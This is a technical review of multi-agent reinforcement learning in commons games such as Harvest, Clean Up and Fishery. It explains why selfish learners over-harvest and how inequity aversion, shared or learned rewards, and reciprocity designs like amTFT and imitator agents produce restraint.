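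Rooms that agents could defend made almost no difference to the selfish agents, which earned 71 where each room had one entrance and 69 where it had two. Agents trained on the group's total earned about 340 on both maps. This counts against the idea that defensible space leads selfish learners to look after a patch, but the games differ from the original in ways that could matter. An isolated apple's neighbours regrow at a tenth of the earlier rate, which makes ownership less valuable. Guo and colleagues also gave all the agents one shared network in their main training runs, so no agent could learn to guard a room before the others.

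Walls did offer some protection of another kind. The lone defector did great harm among cooperators on the open map but much less on the map with single-entrance rooms. After stripping one room, it had to find the entrance to the other, so the walls slowed it down without any agent having to defend them.

### Consequences that arrive late

Collecting an apple gives a reward at once, but the resulting loss of regrowth appears tens or hundreds of steps later, mixed with the effects of everything that has happened since. Learning which earlier action caused a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. The lone agent solved it in Harvest, so delay by itself does not explain the collapse there.

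Agents whose interests do not conflict can still learn the worse choice when the reward for the better one is delayed. Willis and colleagues found this in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player Melting Pot game. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat the new ones. Each agent would have earned more for itself by switching to green, but agents that trained in a full group from the start ate red almost exclusively.

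Agents that began alone and gained companions one at a time did learn to eat green mushrooms. This is much easier to learn with two players, because a green mushroom is then worth 1 to its eater, as much as a red one. Some of what looks like selfishness in a trained group may therefore be a failure to learn what benefits the agent itself.

### Costs that fall on others

In Harvest, Willis and colleagues used the same staged training, which distinguishes over-harvesting caused by ignorance of the resource from over-harvesting caused by incentives. Each agent first learned to harvest alone, then trained for 9,000 episodes at each larger group size. The harvest collapsed in groups of five or more. In these groups, over-harvesting at first raised the agents' rewards, but as the others followed, all of them ended up worse off.

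They also skipped the stages and put seven agents that had trained alone straight into one group. These agents had learned how apples regrow and how to look after a patch, but had never trained with competitors. Trained on their own rewards in a group where six others shared the benefit of looking after a patch, they too failed to settle on sustainable harvesting.

In the Schelling diagram that Willis and colleagues drew from such agents, defecting brought more reward than cooperating whatever the others did. Guo and colleagues, as described earlier, found that defecting lost this advantage when everyone else cooperated. The results may differ because the defectors in the first study had learned to harvest alone before they turned greedy, and so were better at harvesting. Whether Harvest is a problem of mistrust alone or of temptation as well seems to depend on which policy represents "defection".

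### Partners who are learning too

When an agent tries leaving an apple, what it learns depends on how its neighbours behave at the time. If one of them eats the apple, the agent gains nothing from restraint and becomes less likely to try it again. Its neighbours may become more patient later, but by then the agent has learned to grab apples. Each agent is adapting to behaviour that the others will soon change. Danassis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the probability of an update in the right direction falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

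Exploration makes matters worse because all the agents explore at once. In the original Harvest experiment, each agent still chose a tenth of its actions at random at the end of the exploration schedule. At that rate, 90 per cent of steps are free of random choices when there is one agent, but only about 28 per cent (0.9¹²) are when there are twelve.

A few random moves are enough to destroy a patch. Consider an agent that has learned to stand beside a last apple and leave it alone. One of its eight actions would take the apple, so it does so by accident with probability 0.1/8, or 0.0125, at each step. Over a hundred steps, the average time for one neighbouring site to regrow, the chance of an accident is about 72 per cent. The agent then experiences its restraint as having produced nothing. (A sensible agent would learn to stand further away, but it has to discover that as well.)

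In the fishery, these difficulties grew with the number of boats. Danassis and colleagues trained fleets of 2 to 64 boats and found that larger fleets needed more fish per boat before they learned to keep the stock alive. Without help, fleets of 32 and 64 boats kept it alive only where the fish would have survived even with every boat at full effort. At the scarcest level where those fleets lasted, the boats showed little restraint, all fishing at two-thirds of maximum effort or more.

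The rewards and the algorithm stayed the same, but each boat could now see a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, like the day of the week, and had nothing to do with the fish. On average across the settings compared, the group's total catch rose by 258 per cent and the range of stock sizes at which fishing lasted widened by 46 per cent. In a fleet of four, two boats learned to fish on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. Part of the original failure was therefore due to a lack of coordination rather than a conflict of interest.

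Willis and colleagues found something similar when they removed the conflict by having seven Harvest agents share all rewards equally. The seven agents still collected less in total than one agent alone.

Even with no stock to protect, independent learners can be bad at taking turns. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), two to ten agents race for a single jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets the full reward, those that tie get a fraction, and if everyone arrives together they get nothing. In groups of three or more, Q-learning agents ended up with nearly equal totals, but their scores on a measure of orderly alternation were 7 to 35 per cent below those of agents that acted at random. With two agents, one monopolised the jar. An equality score like the one used in Harvest would reveal the monopoly but not the disorder in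 the larger groups.

### When selfish agents do hold back

Small fleets are an exception to the general failure. Without the cycling signal, four boats in a moderately scarce fishery settled at about 40 per cent of maximum effort each and kept the stock alive. The boats showed restraint, since each could have taken more immediately, but not reciprocity, because they cannot see one another.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive conditions under which such restraint is stable. Their simplest model has two players, each of whom can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit. The benefit is b_A when the environment is in good condition and b_B when it is degraded. If either player refuses to pay, the environment is degraded in the next round, and if both pay, it is good. For two players who always pay, the condition is

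γ > c / (b_A − b_B).

A player who refuses once saves c now, but the environment is degraded in the next round, so the player receives b_B instead of b_A. That loss is worth γ(b_A − b_B) today. After that, both players pay and the environment recovers, so refusing is unprofitable when the discounted loss exceeds c. With the benefits of 5 and 2 and the cost of 1 that Geng and colleagues use, this holds for any discount factor above one third. In their simulations, Q-learning agents that started out refusing learned to pay in both conditions.

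Neither player needs to know what the other did, because the state of the environment carries the consequences. This is the clearest case of selfish learners who restrain themselves without reciprocity. It also explains why large groups are harder. In a version for k players, each contribution c is multiplied by r_A in good conditions or r_B in degraded ones and divided equally. Each refusal adds 1/k to the chance that the environment deteriorates. Always contributing is then stable, for sufficiently patient players, only if

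k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, groups of up to four qualify at a discount factor of 0.999, and groups of up to three at 0.7. A higher discount factor helps, but it cannot compensate for much dilution. In the model, a degraded environment recovers after a single round of full cooperation, whereas a stripped patch in Harvest stays bare until the episode ends.

That difference may reconcile two findings about randomness. Geng and colleagues show that learning from smaller batches of experience, which makes the updates noisier, helps agents move from mutual defection to cooperation. In their game, both outcomes are stable and a mistake does harm for only one round, whereas in a fishery or an apple patch the same kind of mistake can end the harvest.

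Too little exploration can also produce apparent cooperation. In a one-shot version of the two-player game, refusing is always the better action, but agents that start with optimistic estimates and rarely experiment can keep cooperating because they seldom learn what refusing would earn them. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this happens only if fewer than about 29 per cent of actions are exploratory. A cooperative result at a single, low exploration rate may therefore reflect how the agents explored rather than which action earned more.

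Independent learners can also acquire a simple form of reciprocity if they can observe both players' previous moves. Geng and colleagues gave two agents this information in a repeated game with a fixed environment. Starting from mutual defection, the agents learned win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating after a round in which both players made the same choice and defecting after a round in which they differed. An agent following this rule answers a partner's defection with its own, then returns to cooperation once both have defected. Tit-for-tat is not stable under this kind of learning because, if the players are patient enough, the best reply to it is to always cooperate, and an agent that has learned to do that no longer retaliates.

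## Agents given a concern for fairness or for others' rewards

The agents in the last section learned only from their own harvest. Researchers can also add a term to an agent's reward that depends on how the other agents are doing. They call this an intrinsic reward because the agent's own program computes it, rather than the game. Groups with a suitable term can keep apples growing where self-interested groups strip them, but the terms work in different ways. One of the most effective in Harvest leads an agent to fine its neighbours but gives it no direct reason to harvest less itself.

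### The cost of being ahead or behind

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, and mind coming off worse more than coming off better. In a group of N people, person i with payoff rᵢ has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over everyone else. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, and β the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, someone who has 6 while the other four have 10, 6, 6 and 2 loses 5 because of the richer person and only 0.05 because of the poorer one, which leaves 0.95. They describe the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt, and the words are handy as long as they mean only these subtractions.

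The formula assumes that everyone receives their payoff at once. In Harvest, an agent that eats an apple one step before its neighbour would be ahead and then level again, although nothing unfair has happened. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ a further decay. At each step, an agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two penalties, computed from these totals. Every agent can also see everyone's total.

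The guilt and envy terms change behaviour when agents share no resource. In side experiments, two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Selfish agents did not press it. Agents with the guilt term often pressed a button that gave apples to a poorer partner, even when the apples came from their own supply. Agents with the envy term pressed a button that removed a richer partner's apples, though they gained none themselves.

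### Guilt in Clean Up, envy in Harvest

When all five agents in Clean Up had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a large total reward, which selfish agents failed to do. An agent that is ahead can shrink its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. The envy term did not help, because an envious agent can fine a neighbour that never cleans, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

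In Harvest, the pattern was reversed. Guilt in all five agents improved the harvest only slightly, while envy improved it much more, even when only one agent in five had it. The single envious agent fined the others when they over-harvested.

The weights show why an envious agent would give up reward to fine someone. Suppose one neighbour's running total is 10 above the agent's and the other three are level with it. The agent's penalty is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 at every step. Fining that neighbour takes 1 from the agent's total and 50 from the neighbour's. The agent is then no longer behind that neighbour but is 1 behind each of the other three, so its penalty falls to 3.75. If the neighbour had been only three apples ahead, the fine would not have been worth the lost reward.

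Guilt needs more company. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let the running totals fade by a factor of 0.975 per step. At that rate, an agent that stays ahead of all four others pays for each extra apple with a stream of penalties whose discounted sum is

0.05 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.975) ≈ 1.44,

which is more than the apple is worth. If it is ahead of only two of them, the cost halves to 0.72 and eating pays again. By this rough count, guilt restrains an agent only while at least three of the other four have less than it does. A couple of greedy neighbours who keep pace are enough to remove the restraint. This fits the finding by Hughes and colleagues that guilty agents had to make up a large proportion of the group. They add that guilt can maintain cooperation once several agents have stumbled into it, which happens early in Clean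 Up but not in Harvest, where agents learn greed first.

Fines from envious agents took away much of what the group gained, because each hit removes 51 from the group's reward, the value of 51 apples. The policing is also not quite reciprocity, because the penalty depends on how much a neighbour has, not on how it got it. An agent that found a rich patch by luck and harvested it carefully would be as good a target as one that ate the last apple. Over-harvesters tend to be ahead when they over-harvest, so the fines reach them at the right time.

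When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because the gap in rewards appears immediately, while the loss from reduced regrowth comes much later.

### Choosing a target for the split

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how someone weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. If an agent's reward is rᵢ and the others average r̄, the reward angle is θ = arctan(r̄/rᵢ). It is 0° when the agent has everything, 45° when it has as much as the average of the others, and 90° when it has nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ\* and maximises

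rᵢ − w × |θ\* − θ|,

where w sets how much the target matters.

The agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at a time to play. They played HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, each of which dies when an agent eats its last apple. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of 6 to 11 degrees. The table gives each population's total return, with equality in brackets.

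| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

A preference for equal shares had very little effect. The angle is the same whether everyone has one apple or a hundred, so a group that strips its map bare still meets a 45° target perfectly if its members take equal shares. Fehr and Schmidt's penalties have the same limitation. Groups made up entirely of altruists, with a 90° target, harvested the most in HarvestPatch, but the rewards went to a few agents who specialised in eating the apples. Some agents had to eat them even though all were trained to favour the others' rewards.

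Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones in both games. McKee and colleagues credit diversity for this, but their comparison doesn't establish that diversity was the cause. They trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the best mixed population, at 75°, has no uniform counterpart. At 45°, where both kinds exist, the difference is small relative to the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but not detectably in Clean Up. It is safer to conclude that a strong but incomplete concern for others works well.

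Their evidence on restraint is better than most because they measured it directly. In one successful mixed population, they recorded how often each agent ate the last apple of a patch and how early in the episode. Agents with higher target angles left more of these last apples uneaten. They also kept further from the other agents, which spreads the harvest over more patches. In Clean Up, agents with higher target angles cleaned more and went to the river while they could still see apples to eat.

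### Paying everyone the group's total

A simpler remedy is to give every agent the group's total reward. No agent can then gain at the group's expense, but learning becomes harder. If each agent's harvest varies independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation of the total for five agents is √5 times that of one agent's harvest. An agent then needs about five times as many trials to detect the effect of its own actions, and this number grows in proportion to the size of the group. An idle agent's reward also rises as its teammates improve, so training may reinforce the idleness. If the agent tries to help, its early attempts may get in a competent teammate's way and lower everyone's reward.

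Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which one agent is active and the other idle. Sunehag and colleagues reduced the problem by training a network to split the team's expected reward into a sum of individual parts, so that each agent learns from its own part.

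Idleness does less damage in Harvest than elsewhere, since an agent that picks nothing also spares the stock. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues' group-reward agents did so well on the open map. In Clean Up, somebody has to work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave two agents the average of their rewards, and in all ten runs one agent cleaned while the other hardly did. But pairs of selfish agents also split up this way in all ten runs, so shared reward cannot be the only cause. In a four-agent version in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), one agent under group reward took nearly all the apples while another mostly cleaned, so neither was idle. Agents with equal rewards have no reason to care which of them collects the apples, and a division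 of labour can be efficient, but it leaves each agent with only half of the skills that the game requires.

Full sharing is also more than the incentives require. Willis and colleagues estimate a game's "self-interest level", the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep before defection starts to pay. For Hardin's pasture, with damage c per animal and N herdsmen, it has a simple form. If everyone keeps a share s of their income and divides the rest equally among the others, the owner's gain from the animal is

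s(1 − c/N) − (1 − s)c/N = s − c/N.

With ten herdsmen and damage of 5, a herdsman who keeps up to half of his reward and shares the rest still loses by adding the animal. Willis and colleagues trained agents with this degree of sharing in Melting Pot games, and the agents reached good outcomes for the group in the games that were true dilemmas.

Wei and colleagues also tried a partial concern for the other agent, with separate settings for altruism and fairness. An agent with return R_self, whose partner has R_other, maximises

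(a × R_self^ρ + (1 − a) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight on the agent's own return is a. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ make uneven splits worth less. With equal weights, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 at ρ = 1 but 4 at ρ = 0.5. The best agents gave their own return a weight of only 0.3. In a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse pairs. They earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs given their average reward. In Harvest they earned 0.72, compared with 0.58 for pairs given their average reward and 0.49 for selfish pairs.

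Varying the two settings showed that altruism caused the restraint in Harvest. The late decline in the harvest disappeared once agents put enough weight on the partner's return, whereas moderate changes in ρ made no significant difference. The selfish pairs already had an equality score of 0.99, so there was almost no inequality to correct. These Harvest comparisons used a single random seed and mostly two agents, the easiest group size.

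### What the comparison of rewards assumes

All these motives compare rewards across agents, which makes sense only if the same number means the same thing for each. In Demir and colleagues' example of the two prisoners, one has a previous conviction. He serves six years to his partner's one if both stay silent, and five to his partner's three if only he betrays. If he is selfish, betrayal saves him one year. With the envy penalty it is worth 1 + 3α, because it also narrows the gap between their sentences from five years to two. The penalty is meant to encourage cooperation, but here it makes betrayal more attractive to the worse-off player. Demir and colleagues found this kind of failure in sequential games with unequal agents, and got cooperation to emerge faster by rescaling each agent's running total between the lowest and highest values it had reached so far.

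The comparison also requires agents to know one another's rewards, which people and competing firms do not know. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that information. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the prediction to what it observes of the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place. Agents with these estimates cooperated better than selfish ones in all three games tested. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but the extra went almost entirely to one agent. Mohamed and colleagues note that the agents' estimates were weakest in that game, where the large penalty for being hit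 by a beam dominated the predictions.

### Which motives survive selection

Hughes and colleagues chose the weights by hand, whereas Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution to set them. A small neural network computed each agent's intrinsic reward from running totals of all five players' rewards. The agents learned to play by ordinary reinforcement learning, while over a longer timescale the program copied and mutated the reward networks that did best.

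The results depended on how evolution selected the reward networks and how the program matched players. In the first arrangement, each agent had its own reward network, evolution selected networks by that agent's own return, and the program matched players at random. These groups did no better in Clean Up than groups without any social motive, and only moderately better in Harvest. Selection favored networks that let an agent profit from others' generosity over networks that made the agent itself generous. In the second arrangement, all five players in an episode used the same reward network, and evolution selected it by the group's total return. These groups did about as well as the agents with hand-chosen inequity aversion.

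Individual selection, like group-level selection, worked when the program matched cooperative agents with one another, so that generous agents met few exploiters. Matching had no effect on agents without a social motive. It also required a reliable sign of cooperativeness. In Harvest, the program treated agents as cooperative if they had earned less than the group's average, so an agent that was merely bad at finding apples would also count.

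Different motives evolved in the two games. In Clean Up, it was enough for agents to find the others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a guard against over-exploitation by others.

### A reward learned from ranked episodes

Caftory and colleagues supply no social motive in advance, only a criterion for judging a whole game. Five agents play Harvest, and a program scores each finished episode, for example by its efficiency. A network, the reward model, then learns to assign a reward to every observation and action so that better episodes add up to more. If the rewards in two episodes sum to s₁ and s₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

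exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)),

and training adjusts the network to make these probabilities match the actual rankings. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent. The agents never receive the reward for apples itself. Each learns by PPO from what the shared model predicts for its own view and action.

This is the learned reward that let PPO agents escape the collapse. In one variant, the model compared whole episodes, combining the experience of all five agents. It learned to assign less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four apples around it, although it was not given the rule for how apples regrow. In the other variant, the model compared the experience of single agents, and every agent in a better episode counted as better, even a greedy one. That model did not show this distinction between apples, but its agents also reached a sustainable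 harvest.

The agents improved on what the score measured, but not necessarily on anything else. Equality steadily declined in the second variant when efficiency was the only criterion, but stayed high when Caftory and colleagues multiplied efficiency by equality to get the score. The experiment used five runs in a single game. An exact formula produced the rankings, so the results do not show how well the method would work with inconsistent human judges.

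### Whether the agents learn sustainability

These agents learned sustainable policies by trial and error, such as leaving the last apples alone, spreading out over the patches or cleaning the river before the orchard was empty. But the designer gave them the incentive to take account of the stock or one another, by writing it into the reward or, in Wang and colleagues' case, into the rule for selecting the reward.

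These results show that a fairly simple motive, if an agent has it, is enough to produce restraint in a complicated world with delayed consequences. They don't show where such a motive would come from in a population that lacks it, and the experiment with individual selection suggests that it would not arise by default. Caftory and colleagues come closest to having the value of restraint emerge from the agents' training, since their model learned from outcomes alone that lone apples matter, but the designers still chose the group's outcomes as the goal.

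The case of the single envious agent in Harvest is unusual because the designer gave a social motive only to that agent. It fined its four neighbours for over-harvesting, and they learned to harvest more sustainably out of self-interest.

### Self-interested newcomers

Whether a selfish agent can exploit such a group depends on the group's motive. Altruists with a 90° target are the easiest to exploit because a newcomer that takes everything moves them closer to their target. Results from McKee and colleagues' mixed populations are consistent with this. The higher an agent's target, the smaller its reward relative to the others', so the less generous members got the larger shares.

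Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". An agent incurs no guilt penalty towards anyone who has more than it does, so the others have no reason to punish a newcomer that gets ahead. The newcomer also weakens their restraint, because each of them is now penalised for being ahead of one fewer player, and in Harvest this leads everyone to over-harvest more. Wang and colleagues' shared reward network avoids the problem only because no player with a different motive can enter the group.

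Envious agents are harder to exploit, since a newcomer that pulls ahead attracts fines. But those fines also burden the group, and would fall on a skilful harvester as readily as on a greedy one. To test directly whether a group can be exploited, researchers could fix the policies of its trained agents, add a selfish learner and check whether it ends up earning more by over-harvesting than by holding back. The learner would gain from restraint only if the group treated it differently depending on what it did. Some designs try to achieve this by rewarding an agent for matching how helpful its partner has been, or for keeping up a reputation as a contributor, as in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). Such motives depend on a partner's conduct, whereas the ones above depend only on how much the partner has.

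## Agents built to return the treatment they receive

A selfish agent has a reason to hold back if overharvesting leads its partner to treat it worse. Researchers have therefore designed agents that harvest sparingly when their partner does and retaliate when it takes too much. Selfish agents that train with them can learn restraint without any change to their own rewards, provided the retaliation comes soon enough.

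### How soon a reply has to come

Suppose two agents share a resource. At each step, each gets a reward of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both over-use it. If only one over-uses it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the partner's behaviour never changes, over-use always gives an agent a higher reward: 5 instead of 3 if the partner holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner over-uses.

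Now suppose the partner holds back at first, but answers over-use after d steps by over-using the resource itself from then on. The greedy learner gets 5 for d steps and 1 at every later step, whereas restraint would have brought 3 throughout. It gains 2 at each of the first d steps and loses 2 at every step after that. With a discount factor γ, the gain is worth 2(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ) and the loss 2γ^d/(1 − γ), so over-use stops paying when

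γ^d ≥ 1/2.

Many of these experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. Since 0.99^68 is about 0.505 and 0.99^69 is just under 0.5, a reply that comes more than 68 steps later can't deter the learner, even if it lasts forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is six steps.

The later a forgiving partner starts to retaliate, the longer it has to continue. If it retaliates for k steps and then returns to restraint, the condition becomes γ^d(2 − γ^k) ≥ 1. With γ = 0.99, retaliation that starts after 10 steps has to last 12 steps, and retaliation that starts after 50 has to last 106. Forgiveness probably helps in training, though. A learner that still explores at random will over-use the resource early in almost every episode. If the partner then retaliates for good, restraint only lets the partner exploit the learner for the rest of that episode, and the learner rarely experiences the rewards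 of mutual restraint.

### Switching between two trained policies

Tit-for-tat has no single cooperative move to copy in a game made up of many small movements. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) instead trained two policies in advance and had the agent choose between them. The selfish policy comes from agents trained on their own rewards, and the cooperative policy comes from agents trained on both players' rewards. The resulting agent, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), starts with the cooperative policy and switches to the selfish one when its partner defects.

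Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the amTFT agent estimates how much the partner gains by doing so, either from a learned Q-function or by simulating how the game would continue. It adds the gain to a running total, the partner's "debit". Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough to cancel it. With the payoffs above, the partner gains 2 from each step of over-using alone and loses 2 from each step of mutual over-use, so the punishment lasts about as long as the offence.

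In the game of Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. AmTFT agents cooperate almost perfectly in this game, and Lerer and Peysakhovich also found that a selfish learner could learn to cooperate with an amTFT partner. However, training the cooperative policy requires knowing the partner's rewards, and calculating the debit requires observing every action the partner takes and accurately predicting its consequences.

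### Judging a partner by one's own harvest

The same two researchers then designed an agent that needs to see only its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, keep the two pre-trained policies but change the rule for switching. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold T, and otherwise plays the selfish policy. The threshold is

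T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is the average reward it would get if both cooperated, ρ_CD the average it would get by cooperating with a defector, and α a small allowance for bad luck.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees about the agent. If its partner always cooperates, the two end up in mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold T, the partner earns no more in the long run than it would under mutual defection. A partner that has defected can also speed up the return to cooperation by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologising with flowers.

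They tested the design in Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Fish appear on each side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3, so cooperation means letting the young ones pass. If one fish starts on each side, two restrained agents get 3 each and two greedy agents get 1 each. A greedy agent with a restrained partner gets 4, and the partner gets nothing. The temptation is slightly weaker than in the example above, where an agent that over-uses the resource alone gets 5, but the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

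Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under each kind of reward. The selfish pairs learned to catch every fish they could, while the pairs that valued both agents' rewards learned to leave the young ones. Agents that switched between the two policies kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them, including defectors they had not trained with. Partners did better by cooperating with these agents than by defecting. But the partners had fixed policies, so the experiment doesn't show that a selfish learner would discover this incentive to cooperate.

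Because the agent averages its payoffs, it responds more slowly to a partner that turns greedy later in the game. With the allowance of 0.05 used in Fishery, and payoffs to a restrained agent of 3 when its partner is restrained and 0 when its partner is greedy, the threshold is 2.85. If the partner turns greedy after 100 steps of mutual restraint, the agent's average falls below the threshold after six more steps. After 1,500 steps of mutual restraint, this takes 79 steps. The allowance also lets a partner cheat occasionally without a response. In the example with a payoff of 5 for lone over-use, a partner that over-used the resource in just under one step in twenty would keep the agent's average above the threshold and earn almost 3.1 per step.

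Luck is a more serious problem. In one version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so both do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. A partner of the reward-watching agent did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the 2-point loss with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, which is the same on average. In games of 1,000 steps, the partner now did 5.7 points better by defecting, because the agent often took too long to detect the defection. With an amTFT agent, which judges actions rather than their outcomes, the advantage of cooperating was 2.6 points before the change and 2.5 after.

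An agent that tracks only its own rewards would also fail the control test for reciprocity, in which apples disappear without a partner taking them. It would respond as if a partner had taken too many, by over-harvesting a stock that was already low.

The two guarantees assume that the long-run average reward from any pair of policies doesn't depend on the state in which the game starts. Many commons violate this assumption. Fishery meets it because new fish keep appearing whatever the agents do. Harvest doesn't meet it within an episode, because nothing grows on a map that starts bare. Fishery therefore tests reciprocity over a shared catch, but its agents can't destroy the supply of fish.

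### Imitators and innovators

Eccles and colleagues wanted agents that could match degrees of cooperation, work in groups of more than two, and learn while playing instead of relying on two policies prepared in advance. Their groups contain one "innovator", which learns only from its own rewards, and one or more "imitators". Both learn by actor-critic training, but an imitator gets an extra reward for being as nice to others as the innovator is.

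To measure niceness, each imitator trains a separate "niceness network" on the innovator's states and actions and its own rewards. The network estimates two quantities. V(s) is the discounted return that the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if the innovator then takes action a. The niceness of the action is the difference:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

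If the imitator could expect 10 apples' worth of return before the innovator acted and can expect only 8 once the innovator has eaten the last apple of a patch, the niceness of eating it is −2. The niceness of an agent's behaviour up to step t is a sum that fades with time:

N = Σᵢ 0.95^(t−i) n(sᵢ, aᵢ).

An action counts for half after about 14 steps and for only 3 per cent after 68, so the imitator responds mainly to recent treatment and forgives old offences. Its extra reward at each step is

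r_int = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)².

The imitator loses reward for being either less nice or nicer than the innovator. The program divides this intrinsic reward, r_int, by its average size in a batch of experience, multiplies it by a constant that sets its weight, and adds it to the reward from the game.

The imitator has to evaluate its own actions as well as the innovator's, so it runs its own states and actions through the same network. This in effect estimates how much an action would help or hurt the imitator if the innovator had taken it. The imitator therefore doesn't need access to anyone else's rewards, but it does need access to the innovator's states and actions.

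This change of perspective is unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, because the network has hardly any data on them. Eccles and colleagues therefore add a correction term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = c × D_KL(π_imitator(s), π̂_innovator(s)).

Here π_imitator(s) is the imitator's probability for each action in state s, π̂_innovator(s) is its estimate of the innovator's probabilities, and c is a weight. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. An action that the imitator takes half the time and the innovator one time in a hundred adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 2, to the divergence, while an action that both take half the time adds nothing. The correction keeps the imitator close to behaviour that the network can evaluate.

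A simpler type of imitator replaces the network with a hand-written measure. In Clean Up, the measure counts recent cleaning. In Harvest, it uses the number of apples near each apple an agent eats, up to three, so eating from dense patches scores well and eating isolated apples scores badly.

Niceness is relative to what the innovator usually does. In Coins, the network's average estimate for taking a coin of the wrong colour was −0.35, although the actual loss is 2. The estimate was smaller because part of the harm was already counted when the innovator moved towards the coin, and because V allows for the innovator's habits. Q − V averages zero over the actions an innovator usually takes in a given state, so habitual greed counts as neutral. The imitator can still follow a greedy innovator, because the same standard applies to both, and an imitator that behaved better than the innovator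 usually does would count as too nice.

### Restraint in Harvest

The Harvest groups had one innovator and four imitators. Eccles and colleagues measured sustainability as the average fraction of the episode that had passed when agents collected each apple. An even harvest would score 0.5, and a group of purely selfish agents scored 0.1, equivalent to collecting apples at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode, on average.

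Groups with imitators also began to deplete the apples earlier in the episode as they got better at collecting them. But their sustainability and total harvest rose again later in training, and both ended higher than in the selfish groups. The recovery was stronger and came sooner with the hand-written measure, as expected, since those imitators did not have to learn what counts as harmful. Equality stayed high throughout.

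In a typical episode after training with the niceness network, the innovator takes a sustainable path through the apples and the imitators try to do the same. The group still comes fairly close to ruining the stock. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity may help, because each agent then has a larger effect on the others and the niceness network gets a clearer signal.

The published evidence does not establish how the imitators responded when the innovator was greedy. Agents in this version of Harvest can fine one another as well as strip patches, and the network would count a fine as unkind. Retaliating by over-harvesting also does lasting damage, unlike retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that later forgives cannot bring back a stripped patch.

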